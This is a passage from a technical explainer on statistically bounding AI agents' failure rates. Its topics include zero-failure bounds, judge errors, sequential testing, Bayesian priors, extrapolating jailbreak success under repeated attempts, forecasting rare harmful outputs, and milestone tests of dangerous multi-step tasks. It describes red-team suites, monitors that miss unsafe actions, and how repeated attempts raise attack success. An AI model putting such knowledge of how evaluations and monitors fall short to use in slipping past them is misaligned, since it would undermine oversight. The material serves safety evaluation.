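It is a strong assumption that the judge misses nothing. If the judge catches a share s of the unsafe rollouts, the clean result bounds s × p, so the bound on p is 1/s times as large. With a judge that catches 80%, a 0.1% limit requires 3,744 clean rollouts instead of 2,995. If the judge never detects leaks in meeting titles, no number of rollouts will bound their rate.

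Even a fairly accurate judge can make too many errors to support a low limit on the failure rate. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) computed exact bounds from 1,000 trials of how agents choose their tools. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 200 outcomes, and correcting the failures it had passed moved the bounds by up to 5 percentage points. An error of that size matters little for an agent that fails a third of the time, but it is five times as large as a 1% limit.

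Finally, the evaluator must *fix the stopping rule beforehand*. A test can plan for 299 rollouts if it allows no failures, 473 if it allows one, or 628 if it allows two, but moving from one plan to the next after each failure makes a false pass more likely. Someone who checks at every such step up to 1,049 rollouts, and stops at the first pass, will pass an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% about 13% of the time instead of 5%. Restarting the count after each failure is worse. If the repairs between attempts do nothing, the same agent will eventually produce 299 clean rollouts in a row, on average after about 1,900 in total.

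### A low average can hide a bad scenario

Suppose 50 scenarios get 60 independent rollouts each, and none of the 3,000 rollouts fails. The average failure rate over these scenarios is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound still holds if some scenarios are riskier than others, because uneven risks make zero failures slightly less likely than equal risks with the same average.

The bound for any single scenario is much weaker, at 4.9% with 60 clean rollouts. The agent could leak personnel records in nearly one out of twenty rollouts of one scenario and never fail in the other 49, and the average failure rate would still be below 0.1%. The average is the wrong figure to report if that scenario matters most.

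If an evaluation bounds 50 scenarios separately and each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 92%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the bounds, giving each one 5%/50, or 0.1%. Solving 0.99^n = 0.001 and rounding up gives 688 rollouts. Showing with joint 95% confidence that every scenario's failure rate is below 1% therefore takes 688 rollouts without a failure in each scenario, or 34,400 in all.

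Correcting for multiple claims can undo results that looked solid individually. In a pilot comparing ways for agents to recover from failures, Xu and colleagues could identify a best action at only one of 12 saved states, and at none after the correction.

An all-or-nothing claim needs fewer rollouts. If the evaluator commits in advance to making no claim unless all 50 scenarios are free of failures, 299 rollouts per scenario are enough, or 14,950 in total. A scenario with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of producing no failures in 299 rollouts, so a suite containing such a scenario has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a single failure in any scenario leaves the evaluator with no claim, whereas the 34,400 rollouts also support a list of which scenarios passed.

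### Checking results as they come in

Sequential testing lets the evaluator check the results during the test and stop once they are clear enough. In the simplest version, the test allows no failures, so the evaluator can stop at the first one without changing any agent's chance of passing. If the planned length is 299 rollouts, an agent that fails 5% of the time needs 20 on average, and an agent that fails 0.1% of the time needs 259. Stopping early therefore shortens the test mostly for agents that fail often.

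Stopping early to *pass* an agent needs a rule that remains valid however often the evaluator looks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only for a number of queries chosen in advance. One valid rule is a running score, here for a limit of 1%:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each safe rollout, multiply it by 0.999/0.99, which is about 1.009. This is how much likelier a safe rollout is from an agent that fails 0.1% of the time than from one that fails 1% of the time.
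3. After each unsafe rollout, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
4. Pass the agent if the score reaches 20.

For an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.999/0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. At higher failure rates, the game is unfavorable and the chance is smaller. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every rollout and still pass an unacceptable agent at most 5% of the time.

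If no rollout fails, the score reaches 20 after 332 rollouts instead of 299, so checking results during the test requires 11% more rollouts in that case. With one failure, the agent needs 587 rollouts in total instead of 473. But because the rule adapts to the results, it can require fewer rollouts on average. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time passes after about 445 rollouts on average, while a fixed test that passes the same agent 97% of the time takes 628. The evaluator also needs to set a maximum number of rollouts, since a bad agent's score may never reach 20.

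Some methods extend this idea from a pass or fail decision to an estimate. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each result, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses one to determine when a game-playing agent's average payoff has been measured precisely enough. *CELEUS* (2026) combines this kind of guarantee with a method for choosing the most informative test questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that the reduction in testing depends on how hard the decision is. An agent whose failure rate is just below the limit will need a long test under any valid rule.

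### Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites

Most published safety tests have a few hundred prompts, which is enough to support some claims but far too few for others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out which claims eight widely used suites can support. AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such requests, the chance that 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers is 0.999^520, or 59%. For the largest suite, which has 2,100 items, the chance is still 12%. At a failure rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep this chance below 5%.

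Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one, so a suite that can show a model's rate is below 1% may still be unable to show that the model has improved. The suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit took only the number of items from each suite, and Kaur assumed the harm rates without testing any models. The suites also measure different things, such as refusals of harmless requests and answers to multiple-choice questions about safety. The results describe what a test of a given size could show, not how good each suite is.

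Kaur also derives a *feasibility limit*, the rate below which no affordable test can produce useful evidence from a clean result. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

which is about e^(−np/2). To cut those odds in half, a test needs about 1.4/p trials, or 138 at a rate of 1%. With a maximum of 100,000 trials, the limit is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. The maximum is an assumption about budgets. The coding-agent study by Bjarnason and colleagues made 60,000 trajectories, so 100,000 rollouts are not out of reach for agents, but long rollouts in realistic environments could lower the maximum considerably.

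Kaur shows that a clean result, meaning no failures, can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, a clean result favors the lower rate by a factor of 1.68, while a single failure favors the higher rate by only 1.19. Common failures should show up in a test of this size, so their absence is informative. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the single failure is stronger evidence, favoring the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result favors the lower rate by 1.30. When one rate is twice the other, the two results are equally strong evidence at a higher rate of about 0.13% for 520 prompts, and this threshold falls in inverse proportion to the number of prompts.

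In Kaur's leading example, the failure rate is 1% and a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both results favor the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate about 2.6 times, so a single failure is fewer than expected under either hypothesis. A failure favors the riskier hypothesis and still carries less evidence than a clean result only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison also assumes that the safer model sometimes fails, so one confirmed leak would still disprove the claim that an agent never leaks a personnel record.

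### How much the independence assumption matters

These calculations treat the prompts as roughly independent. Kaur acknowledges that prompts in real suites often are not, because their writers produce many of them from a few templates. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the failure rate vary between families of prompts, following a flexible curve called a beta distribution.

Suppose the 520 prompts form 20 families of 26, and two prompts from the same family have a correlation of 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance of missing a harm rate of 0.1% rises from 59% to 78%. For a harm rate of 1%, it rises from 0.5% to 8%, so the suite no longer meets the 5% standard. If the suite finds no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to 1.2%. Correlation therefore strengthens Kaur's negative findings about rare harms, while the reassuring findings about common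 harms depend on how similar the prompts are.

For the 3,000 clean rollouts on 50 random scenarios, the same model with a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.32%, between the 0.1% for independent scenarios and the 5.8% for the worst case. Using the effective number of rollouts in the zero-failure formula would give 0.69%, more than twice as high. The effective number describes the variance of an average and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures.

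An expert who sends a hundred messages to a model, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one attack campaign, not a hundred independent trials. But one campaign can provide as much evidence as many prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. When comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. The evaluator has to measure the campaign's success rates on models known to be safe or unsafe, and developers rarely publish those rates. A method that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails.

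### The Bayesian alternative

A 95% confidence bound doesn't mean that this agent's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. A Bayesian analysis gives such a probability, but it needs a *prior*, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about the failure rate before the test.

The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which works roughly like having already seen a failures and b clean rollouts. After n more clean rollouts, the parameters become a and b + n. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, has a = b = 1 and gives a 95% bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three.

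Despite that agreement, Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no failures. Statisticians use several priors that are meant to express ignorance, and these give different bounds. For the 167 patients, the uniform prior gives a bound of 1.8%. Another standard choice, with a = b = 0.5, gives about 1.1%, and smaller values of a and b bring the bound as close to zero as one likes. All of these priors also assign a 50% probability to failure rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a new injection.

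Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer a prior based on real knowledge. They used the old injection's risk of 0.15% as the prior average for the new one and assumed a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, one sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three. Most of that difference comes from the prior, so someone who doubts that the new injection resembles the old one has no reason to accept the smaller bound. Evaluators could similarly base an agent's prior on the previous version's failure rate, but the same doubt would apply if an update changed how the agent works.

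They also argue that cautious bounds can backfire. A screening program for rare genetic disorders had tested about 13,000 babies with no false alarms when it flagged one author's newborn daughter. Using the cautious bound on the false-alarm rate, 3/13,000, gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the average rate under an informed prior gave 5.3%. Overstating the false-alarm rate made the disorder look less likely. The same can happen when a judge flags a rollout and the evaluator uses a deliberately high false-alarm rate to decide whether to investigate.

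Bayesian and conventional statisticians also disagree about stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the Bayesian position that the conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so the evaluator may stop at any time. It adds that changes to the model during the test, or choosing test items based on earlier results, can still undermine the conclusion. But an evaluator with a uniform prior who checks after every rollout passes agents at almost exactly the same points as the evaluator who kept extending the test, and so also passes an agent with a 1% failure rate about 13% of the time within 1,049 rollouts. A Bayesian can reply that 1% is only one of many possible failure rates, and that the stated probabilities are right on average if the prior is right. A regulator who wants a guaranteed limit on how often bad agents pass, whatever their failure rate, should use a sequential rule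 that provides one.

Priors also let an evaluator account for how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A clean result then has to shift the odds toward safe by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5% to that standard takes 915 clean trials, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 92,000.

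### The older argument about software reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language agents existed. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was a failure probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. In 1993 two papers argued that testing alone could never show that software met this requirement.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years. A test with reasonable protection against both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one would need to observe three failures, which would take 342 years.

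If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, multiplying the versions' failure rates gives an extremely low figure, but that figure is valid only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing for independence directly takes as long as testing the whole system. The same problem arises when a monitor checks an agent's actions. If the agent acts unsafely in 1% of rollouts and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe actions on average, the combined failure rate is 0.01% only if the monitor also misses no more than 1% of this agent's unsafe actions. Confirming a rate of 0.01% for the combination takes 29,956 clean rollouts with both running.

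Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no useful prior knowledge and a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only 50%. To believe after those 1,000 hours that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million, the observer must have believed nearly the same thing before the test, because the test adds almost no support for it. Good development methods and a record of similar products can justify a stronger prior, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that they can't make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

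How far this argument applies to agents depends on the failure-rate limit. Testing can support a limit of 0.1% or 0.01% per rollout. About 30,000 clean tests are enough for 0.01%, which was the lowest failure probability per demand that British nuclear industry guidelines at the time allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million clean rollouts, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Some agents fit that description, since an evaluator can run thousands of copies of the calendar scenario in parallel, although a human or another model still has to judge the outcomes.

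In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers had made much longer tests possible. As the statistical uncertainty shrinks, they argue, doubts about the test equipment and the judge become more important. Suppose 3 million clean rollouts support an upper bound of one in a million on the agent's failure rate, but there is a 2% chance that the judge can't recognize the failure at all. If the agent would fail 1% of the time in that case, this possibility alone adds 0.02 × 1%, or 0.02%, to the expected failure rate. That is 200 times the bound, and another 3 million rollouts with the same judge would not reduce it.

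## From one rollout to many uses: repeated attempts and rare failures

A failure rate describes one use of an agent, but a company may run the agent a million times. If the uses are independent and each fails with probability p, all N of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is about 63% when N = 1/p and 95% when N = 3/p. If an evaluator runs 3,000 rollouts without a failure, the results support an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate per use. An agent that fails at that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses, and will almost certainly fail within 10,000. To claim that 1,000 uses have at most a 1% chance of any failure, an evaluator must show that the failure rate is at most about 0.001% per use, which takes roughly 300,000 rollouts without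 a failure. Few evaluators can run that many, so several research groups have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller tests.

### The same query again or a new one

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of rollouts, averaged over all queries, where a *query* is a scenario that consists of a single request. Every query might fail 1% of the time, or 1% of queries might always fail and the rest never fail. If someone picks a query at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, in the first case. In the second case it is 1%, because repeating a query never changes the outcome.

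The chance of at least one failure in N attempts at the same query is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over the queries, where p_i is the failure rate of query i. Doubling a query's failure rate less than doubles its chance of failing at least once, so for a given average rate, the overall chance is highest when all queries have the same rate. Using the average rate in the formula therefore gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true chance.

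If every use is a new, randomly drawn query, only the average failure rate matters, so 100 uses have a 63% chance of at least one failure whether 1% of queries always fail or every query fails 1% of the time. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive both results in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Real use mixes new queries with repeated ones. If 100 people each try a query of their own ten times, the chance of at least one failure is still 63% in the first case but over 99.9% in the second.

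A second independent rollout of each query can distinguish these cases, which look the same after one rollout because about 1% of queries fail in either case. The table compares four populations of queries, each with an average failure rate of 1%. In the middle two, failure rates vary smoothly from query to query.

| Failure rates across queries | Second attempt fails if the first did | At least one failure in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
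|---|---|---|---|
| All 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Moderate spread | 3% | 43% | 78% |
| Wide spread | 10% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of queries always fail | 100% | 1% | 1% |

With cached copies, or with one reused seed on a deterministic system, repeated attempts at a query all give the same result. The data then resemble the last row of the table, whatever the agent's true failure pattern. An evaluator who trusted them would predict a 1% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts for an agent whose true chance is 63%.

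### Fitting the spread of failure rates

The middle rows of the table come from the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for families of prompts, applied here to single queries. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, the average failure rate is a/(a + b). For a given average, a smaller a means a wider spread. The table uses a = 0.5 and a = 0.1. The model treats attempts at the same query as independent, given that query's failure rate.

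The chance that N attempts at a random query are all safe is a product of N factors:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt is safe, given that all earlier ones were. The factors rise toward 1 because a query that has stayed safe through many attempts is probably one of the safer ones. For large N, the share of queries that have not yet failed shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). An evaluator who has made n attempts per query can therefore predict the share that will still be unbroken after N:

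share after N = share after n × (n/N)^a

If 25% of queries have not failed after 100 attempts and a is 0.37, the formula predicts that 25% × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7%, will still not have failed after 1,000 attempts, and that the other 89.3% will have failed at least once.

Feng's team tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They used all 12 combinations of two models, three automated ways of rewording the requests and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict what percentage of requests would get a harmful response within 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

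A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It treats any request that didn't fail in the first 100 attempts as unable to fail. But a request with a 0.1% failure rate has a 90% chance of no failures in 100 attempts, and a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000.

The ranking of two systems can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one way of rewording the requests succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The rewording that overtook the other had a fitted parameter *a* of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the other. A larger *a* means that the risk grows faster with repetition. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula and results both support this reading.) By the same reasoning, an agent that looks safer in a test with one rollout per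 scenario could be more dangerous when users can keep trying.

The assumed beta shape passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. In the others, unusually many requests had failure rates near 0 or 1. The basic model also implies that every request eventually fails. An extended version lets some requests be permanently safe, so the risk levels off below 100%. However, 100 attempts without a failure are too few to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in 100,000. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, by up to 6 points, even though the extrapolation was only tenfold. The tests used single replies from chat models, so they don't show how well the beta shape fits agents.

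Estimating the spread takes several attempts per request. With about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 2.98 points for ten attempts at each of 80 requests, 3.46 for twenty at each of 40, and 3.42 for five at each of 159.

### Forecasting the worst queries

Deployed systems also receive far more distinct queries than any test contains, and the most dangerous of these are probably missing from the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst queries in a small test to forecast how bad the worst query in deployment will be. The method has four steps.

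1. Measure the failure rate p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the likely failure rate of the worst query among n.

The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard shapes, and the method assumes the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

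Suppose the worst query in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. If p is the failure rate, the values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing 4.6 by 1.5 gives 3.07 for the worst query in 10,000, or a failure rate of 4.6%. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a failure rate of 13% for the worst in 100,000.

In most of the misuse experiments, a "failure" meant producing one exact sentence of harmful information, because the probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the extreme-value method forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far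 more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Users usually see one reply to each query, so the worst query isn't the only concern. The chance that n different queries produce at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

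Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure across a deployment can be high even when no single query has a high failure rate. For example, 500,000 queries that each fail 0.001% of the time have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one failure. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast this risk for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for a simpler method.

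An agent's failure rarely consists of one fixed sentence, so an evaluator has to estimate its rate from repeated rollouts. The closest experiment used 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 replies to each, or 500 where failures were rarest. Its forecasts of the worst query's failure rate had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They were also right 75% of the time about whether that rate would exceed 50%. The smaller error is probably partly due to the range of rates, since a rate measured from 100 replies can't fall between zero and 1%.

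Choosing the ten highest rates also favors queries that failed unusually often by chance. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each gets 100 rollouts. About 18 of them will show four or more failures by chance, so the ten highest observed rates will typically all be 4% or above. The fitted line would then predict ever worse queries, even though all the queries are equally likely to fail. An evaluator can correct this by running new rollouts on the highest-scoring queries and estimating their rates from those alone. With cached copies, every measured rate is 0 or 1, so every score is either positive or negative infinity and no line can be fitted.

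The forecasts also assume that deployment brings more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change what they ask for, or when attackers adapt to the model's replies.

### Amplifying a rare failure and correcting back

If an agent fails once in 10,000 rollouts on every query, a test of ordinary size will probably contain no failures to extrapolate from. One solution is to alter the model so that the failure becomes common, measure the failure rate there, and use it to calculate the original model's rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, do this for failures that safety training has made rare. Their method requires the models from before and after that training, and every token probability from both.

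**Amplify.** For each possible next token, the software subtracts the trained model's log-probability from the earlier model's and multiplies the difference by a strength λ. It adds the result to the earlier model's log-probability, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A strength of −1 reproduces the trained model and 0 the earlier one, while positive values exaggerate whatever the training suppressed. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training lowered the probability of the unsafe one from 2% to 0.5%. Each unit increase in λ then multiplies the odds of the unsafe token by about 4, so at λ = 3 its probability is 58%.

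The logarithm of the failure rate often rises almost linearly with λ, then bends as the rate approaches 100%. The best value of λ for measurement is near the top of the linear part. ALE locates it without labeling any rollouts by sampling a small batch at each of several values of λ and measuring how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the earlier model.

**Estimate.** The evaluator draws 1,024 rollouts at the chosen strength and labels them. The count of failures gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failing rollouts give the slope of the line. The slope equals the average speed at which the log-probability of a failing rollout changes with λ. If the failure rate at the chosen strength is P and the slope is s, the estimated rate at a distance D down the line is

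P × e^(−sD)

In the main example, the model had to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it failed if it wrote a comparison whose running time could leak information. At λ = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed, or 12.1%. The trained model is 5.5 units away. A slope of 1.5, for instance, would put its failure rate at 0.003%, and a slope of 1.8 would put it at 0.0006%. A 20% error in the slope therefore changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of about five.

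The same 1,024 rollouts give a second estimate by *importance sampling*, which weights each failure by how much less likely it is under the real model than under the amplified one. This estimate doesn't require a straight line, but it can only include kinds of failure that appear in the amplified batch.

The team had also measured 41 failure rates directly, and the straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate for 37 of them. Some of these rates were below one in 10,000, so low that 1,024 ordinary rollouts would usually contain no failures.

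The main danger is underestimating the failure rate, as one of the four misses shows. For a task that converts a file from one format to another, 100,000 direct rollouts of the trained model produced 8 failures, a rate of 0.008%. ALE's estimate was 0.12 times that, or about one in 100,000. The importance sampling estimate from the same batch was about 24 times too low. For an agent that runs 10,000 times, the direct count implies a 55% chance of at least one failure, while ALE's estimate implies 9%. Eight failures are a small sample, and Reichherzer and colleagues decided on 100,000 rollouts after an interim look at the counts, so the usual confidence interval is not exact. Still, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

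The more likely explanation is that the amplified model failed in a different way. Only one of the eight failing programs also appeared among the amplified failures. Training had taught the model to load the file with a safe function, and all eight programs did so. They failed the security test because they didn't catch an error that the malicious test file triggered. Reversing the training makes the unsafe function more common, but it doesn't necessarily make missing error handlers more common. None of the eight failures demonstrated the vulnerability the test was meant to detect, so even the direct count overstates how often the model wrote dangerous code.

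The evidence so far covers one model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts with short pieces of code. Developers can use ALE, but evaluators of hosted models can't, because they lack the token probabilities. Even for developers, a low estimate doesn't prove that the failure rate is low unless they have some reason to believe that the amplified failures resemble the real ones.

### Success once and success every time

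Studies of harmful requests usually count a success if one response gets one harmful verdict from a judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, compare this with a stricter rule requiring k harmful verdicts out of k. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations they tested, in one case from 96% to 80%. They conclude that published success rates are inflated.

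However, the repeats in this comparison were verdicts by the judge. When the team set the judge's temperature to zero, the success rate was the same at k = 10 as at k = 1, so they attribute the whole decline to randomness in the judge. The decline also doesn't show that the first verdicts were wrong, because a judge that recognizes a harmful response 98% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 82% of the time. One configuration's success rate at k = 10 was 32% with the judge at temperature 1 and 86% at temperature zero, but neither number measures how many responses were actually harmful.

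Repeating the model's *response* answers a different question, and Monteuuis and colleagues adapt the beta-binomial method to it. The result again depends on how failure rates vary between queries. Suppose half of all attempts are harmful. If every query has a 50% failure rate, all ten out of ten attempts are harmful for 0.1% of queries, and at least one is harmful for 99.9%. If half of the queries always produce harm and the other half never do, both figures are 50%.

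The strict count helps someone who wants to know whether a particular prompt works reliably. It is misleading as evidence of safety, because a user who wants harmful help needs only one harmful response. Under the strict count, a model that gives such help in nine attempts out of ten would usually pass as safe at k = 10.

The team also found that selecting test prompts that had passed ten checks in a row, instead of one, raised their later success rate at k = 10 by 12 to 30 points. Many prompts that pass a single check do so by luck, so that first success should not count toward their failure rate.

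The study tested harmful requests only on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to hosted models with stronger safety training.

### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks require an agent to complete several steps in order, such as acquiring a server and then installing software on it. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators divide the task into *milestones* and test each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared state just before it. In these tests, "success" is the unsafe outcome, and a clean result means the agent failed every time.

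In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what such a result implies about an agent that can keep trying. They define an attempt as one try at a single milestone. The answer depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

The team's main example has four milestones with ten clean tests each. If the agent passes each milestone with the same probability p, 40 clean tests imply that p is below 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. They then calculate how many attempts the agent can make while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%.

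- *If a failure sends the agent back to the start*, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, a run of four successes can end at B − 3 different points, and each such run has probability p⁴, or 0.006%. The total chance is therefore at most (B − 3) × p⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation extends this to 185.
- *If the agent keeps its progress*, it needs only four successes at any time. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10 attempts.

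The ten clean tests per milestone are the same in both cases. If the agent keeps its progress and has an 8.8% success rate per milestone, which the tests can't rule out, it would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 attempts.

The number of tests needed also grows with the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. If every failure erases all progress, the number of tests grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts require about 1.8 times as many tests. With a checkpoint halfway, it grows with the square root, and if the agent keeps all its progress, in direct proportion. To support a risk limit of 0.01% over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean tests in the first case and about 16 million in the last. A coding agent is close to the first case if it gets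 a fresh container after every failure, and closer to the last if its files and notes survive.

The 40 clean tests come from a real evaluation in 2024, when Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-milestone task. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The researchers reported a Bayesian upper bound of less than one in 2,700 for the chance that one complete trial succeeds, which does not cover repeated attempts.

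### When attempts share a hidden cause

Multiplying the milestone probabilities is valid only if passing one milestone does not make the next one more likely than estimated from the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong, in which a hidden variable takes the value 1 with probability r at the start of each campaign of attempts. Every attempt in that campaign succeeds if the variable is 1 and fails if it is 0.

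An evaluator who starts a fresh campaign for each test will measure a success rate of r at each of the first two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives r² as the chance of completing both in two attempts, but the true chance is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. With four milestones and r = 8.8%, multiplying gives 0.006%, but the true chance is 8.8%, about 1,500 times as high.

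For a language agent, the hidden variable could be a seed that the software reuses for every request in a campaign, a cached plan, a note in the agent's memory or an unusually helpful user. In the earlier example of an agent with a 1% risk at each of 20 steps, sharing random numbers between steps lowered the chance of a failure from 18% to 1%. Here, sharing raises the chance of completing the task. Both effects occur because when outcomes tend to occur together, it is less likely that at least one of them occurs and more likely that all of them do.

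An evaluator can detect the hidden variable by continuing from states that the agent reached by itself, but not by running separate tests from prepared states, however many. In the example, the agent passes the second milestone at a rate of r from a prepared state, but 100% of the time in campaigns where it has just passed the first.

The calculation therefore requires that the success rate in use never exceeds the success rate from a prepared state, whatever has happened before. The team calls this the *transport assumption* and does not test it. It fails if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if the prepared state lacks something useful that the agent would have created on the way. The calculation also assumes that the agent never skips a milestone or takes another route to the goal. Without any assumption about how the milestones depend on each other, 40 clean milestone tests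 show only that one run through all four succeeds less than 8.8% of the time, which is the same limit that 40 clean tests of the whole task would give.

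## Checking and reporting that rollouts were independent

Most of the calculations so far assume that rollouts are independent. A published failure rate doesn't show whether they were, but the evaluation log, which records every request, response, tool result and label, often does. An outsider with the log can run several checks without running the agent.

### Signs of copying in a log

The quickest check is to look for stored responses. Some caches mark their hits, and others, like OpenRouter's, report zero tokens for them. Hits in a provider's prompt cache are harmless. OpenAI's service gives each tool call a new random ID, so if the same ID appears in two rollouts, both contain the same stored response. A 500-token reply that arrived within a few milliseconds also came from storage.

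A log can contain copies even if it shows none of these signs. A cache may assign new IDs to stored responses, and a reused seed can produce identical rollouts without a cache. An outside reviewer should also check the seed used for each request and group the rollouts by model version and date, in case an update meant that they came from two different agents.

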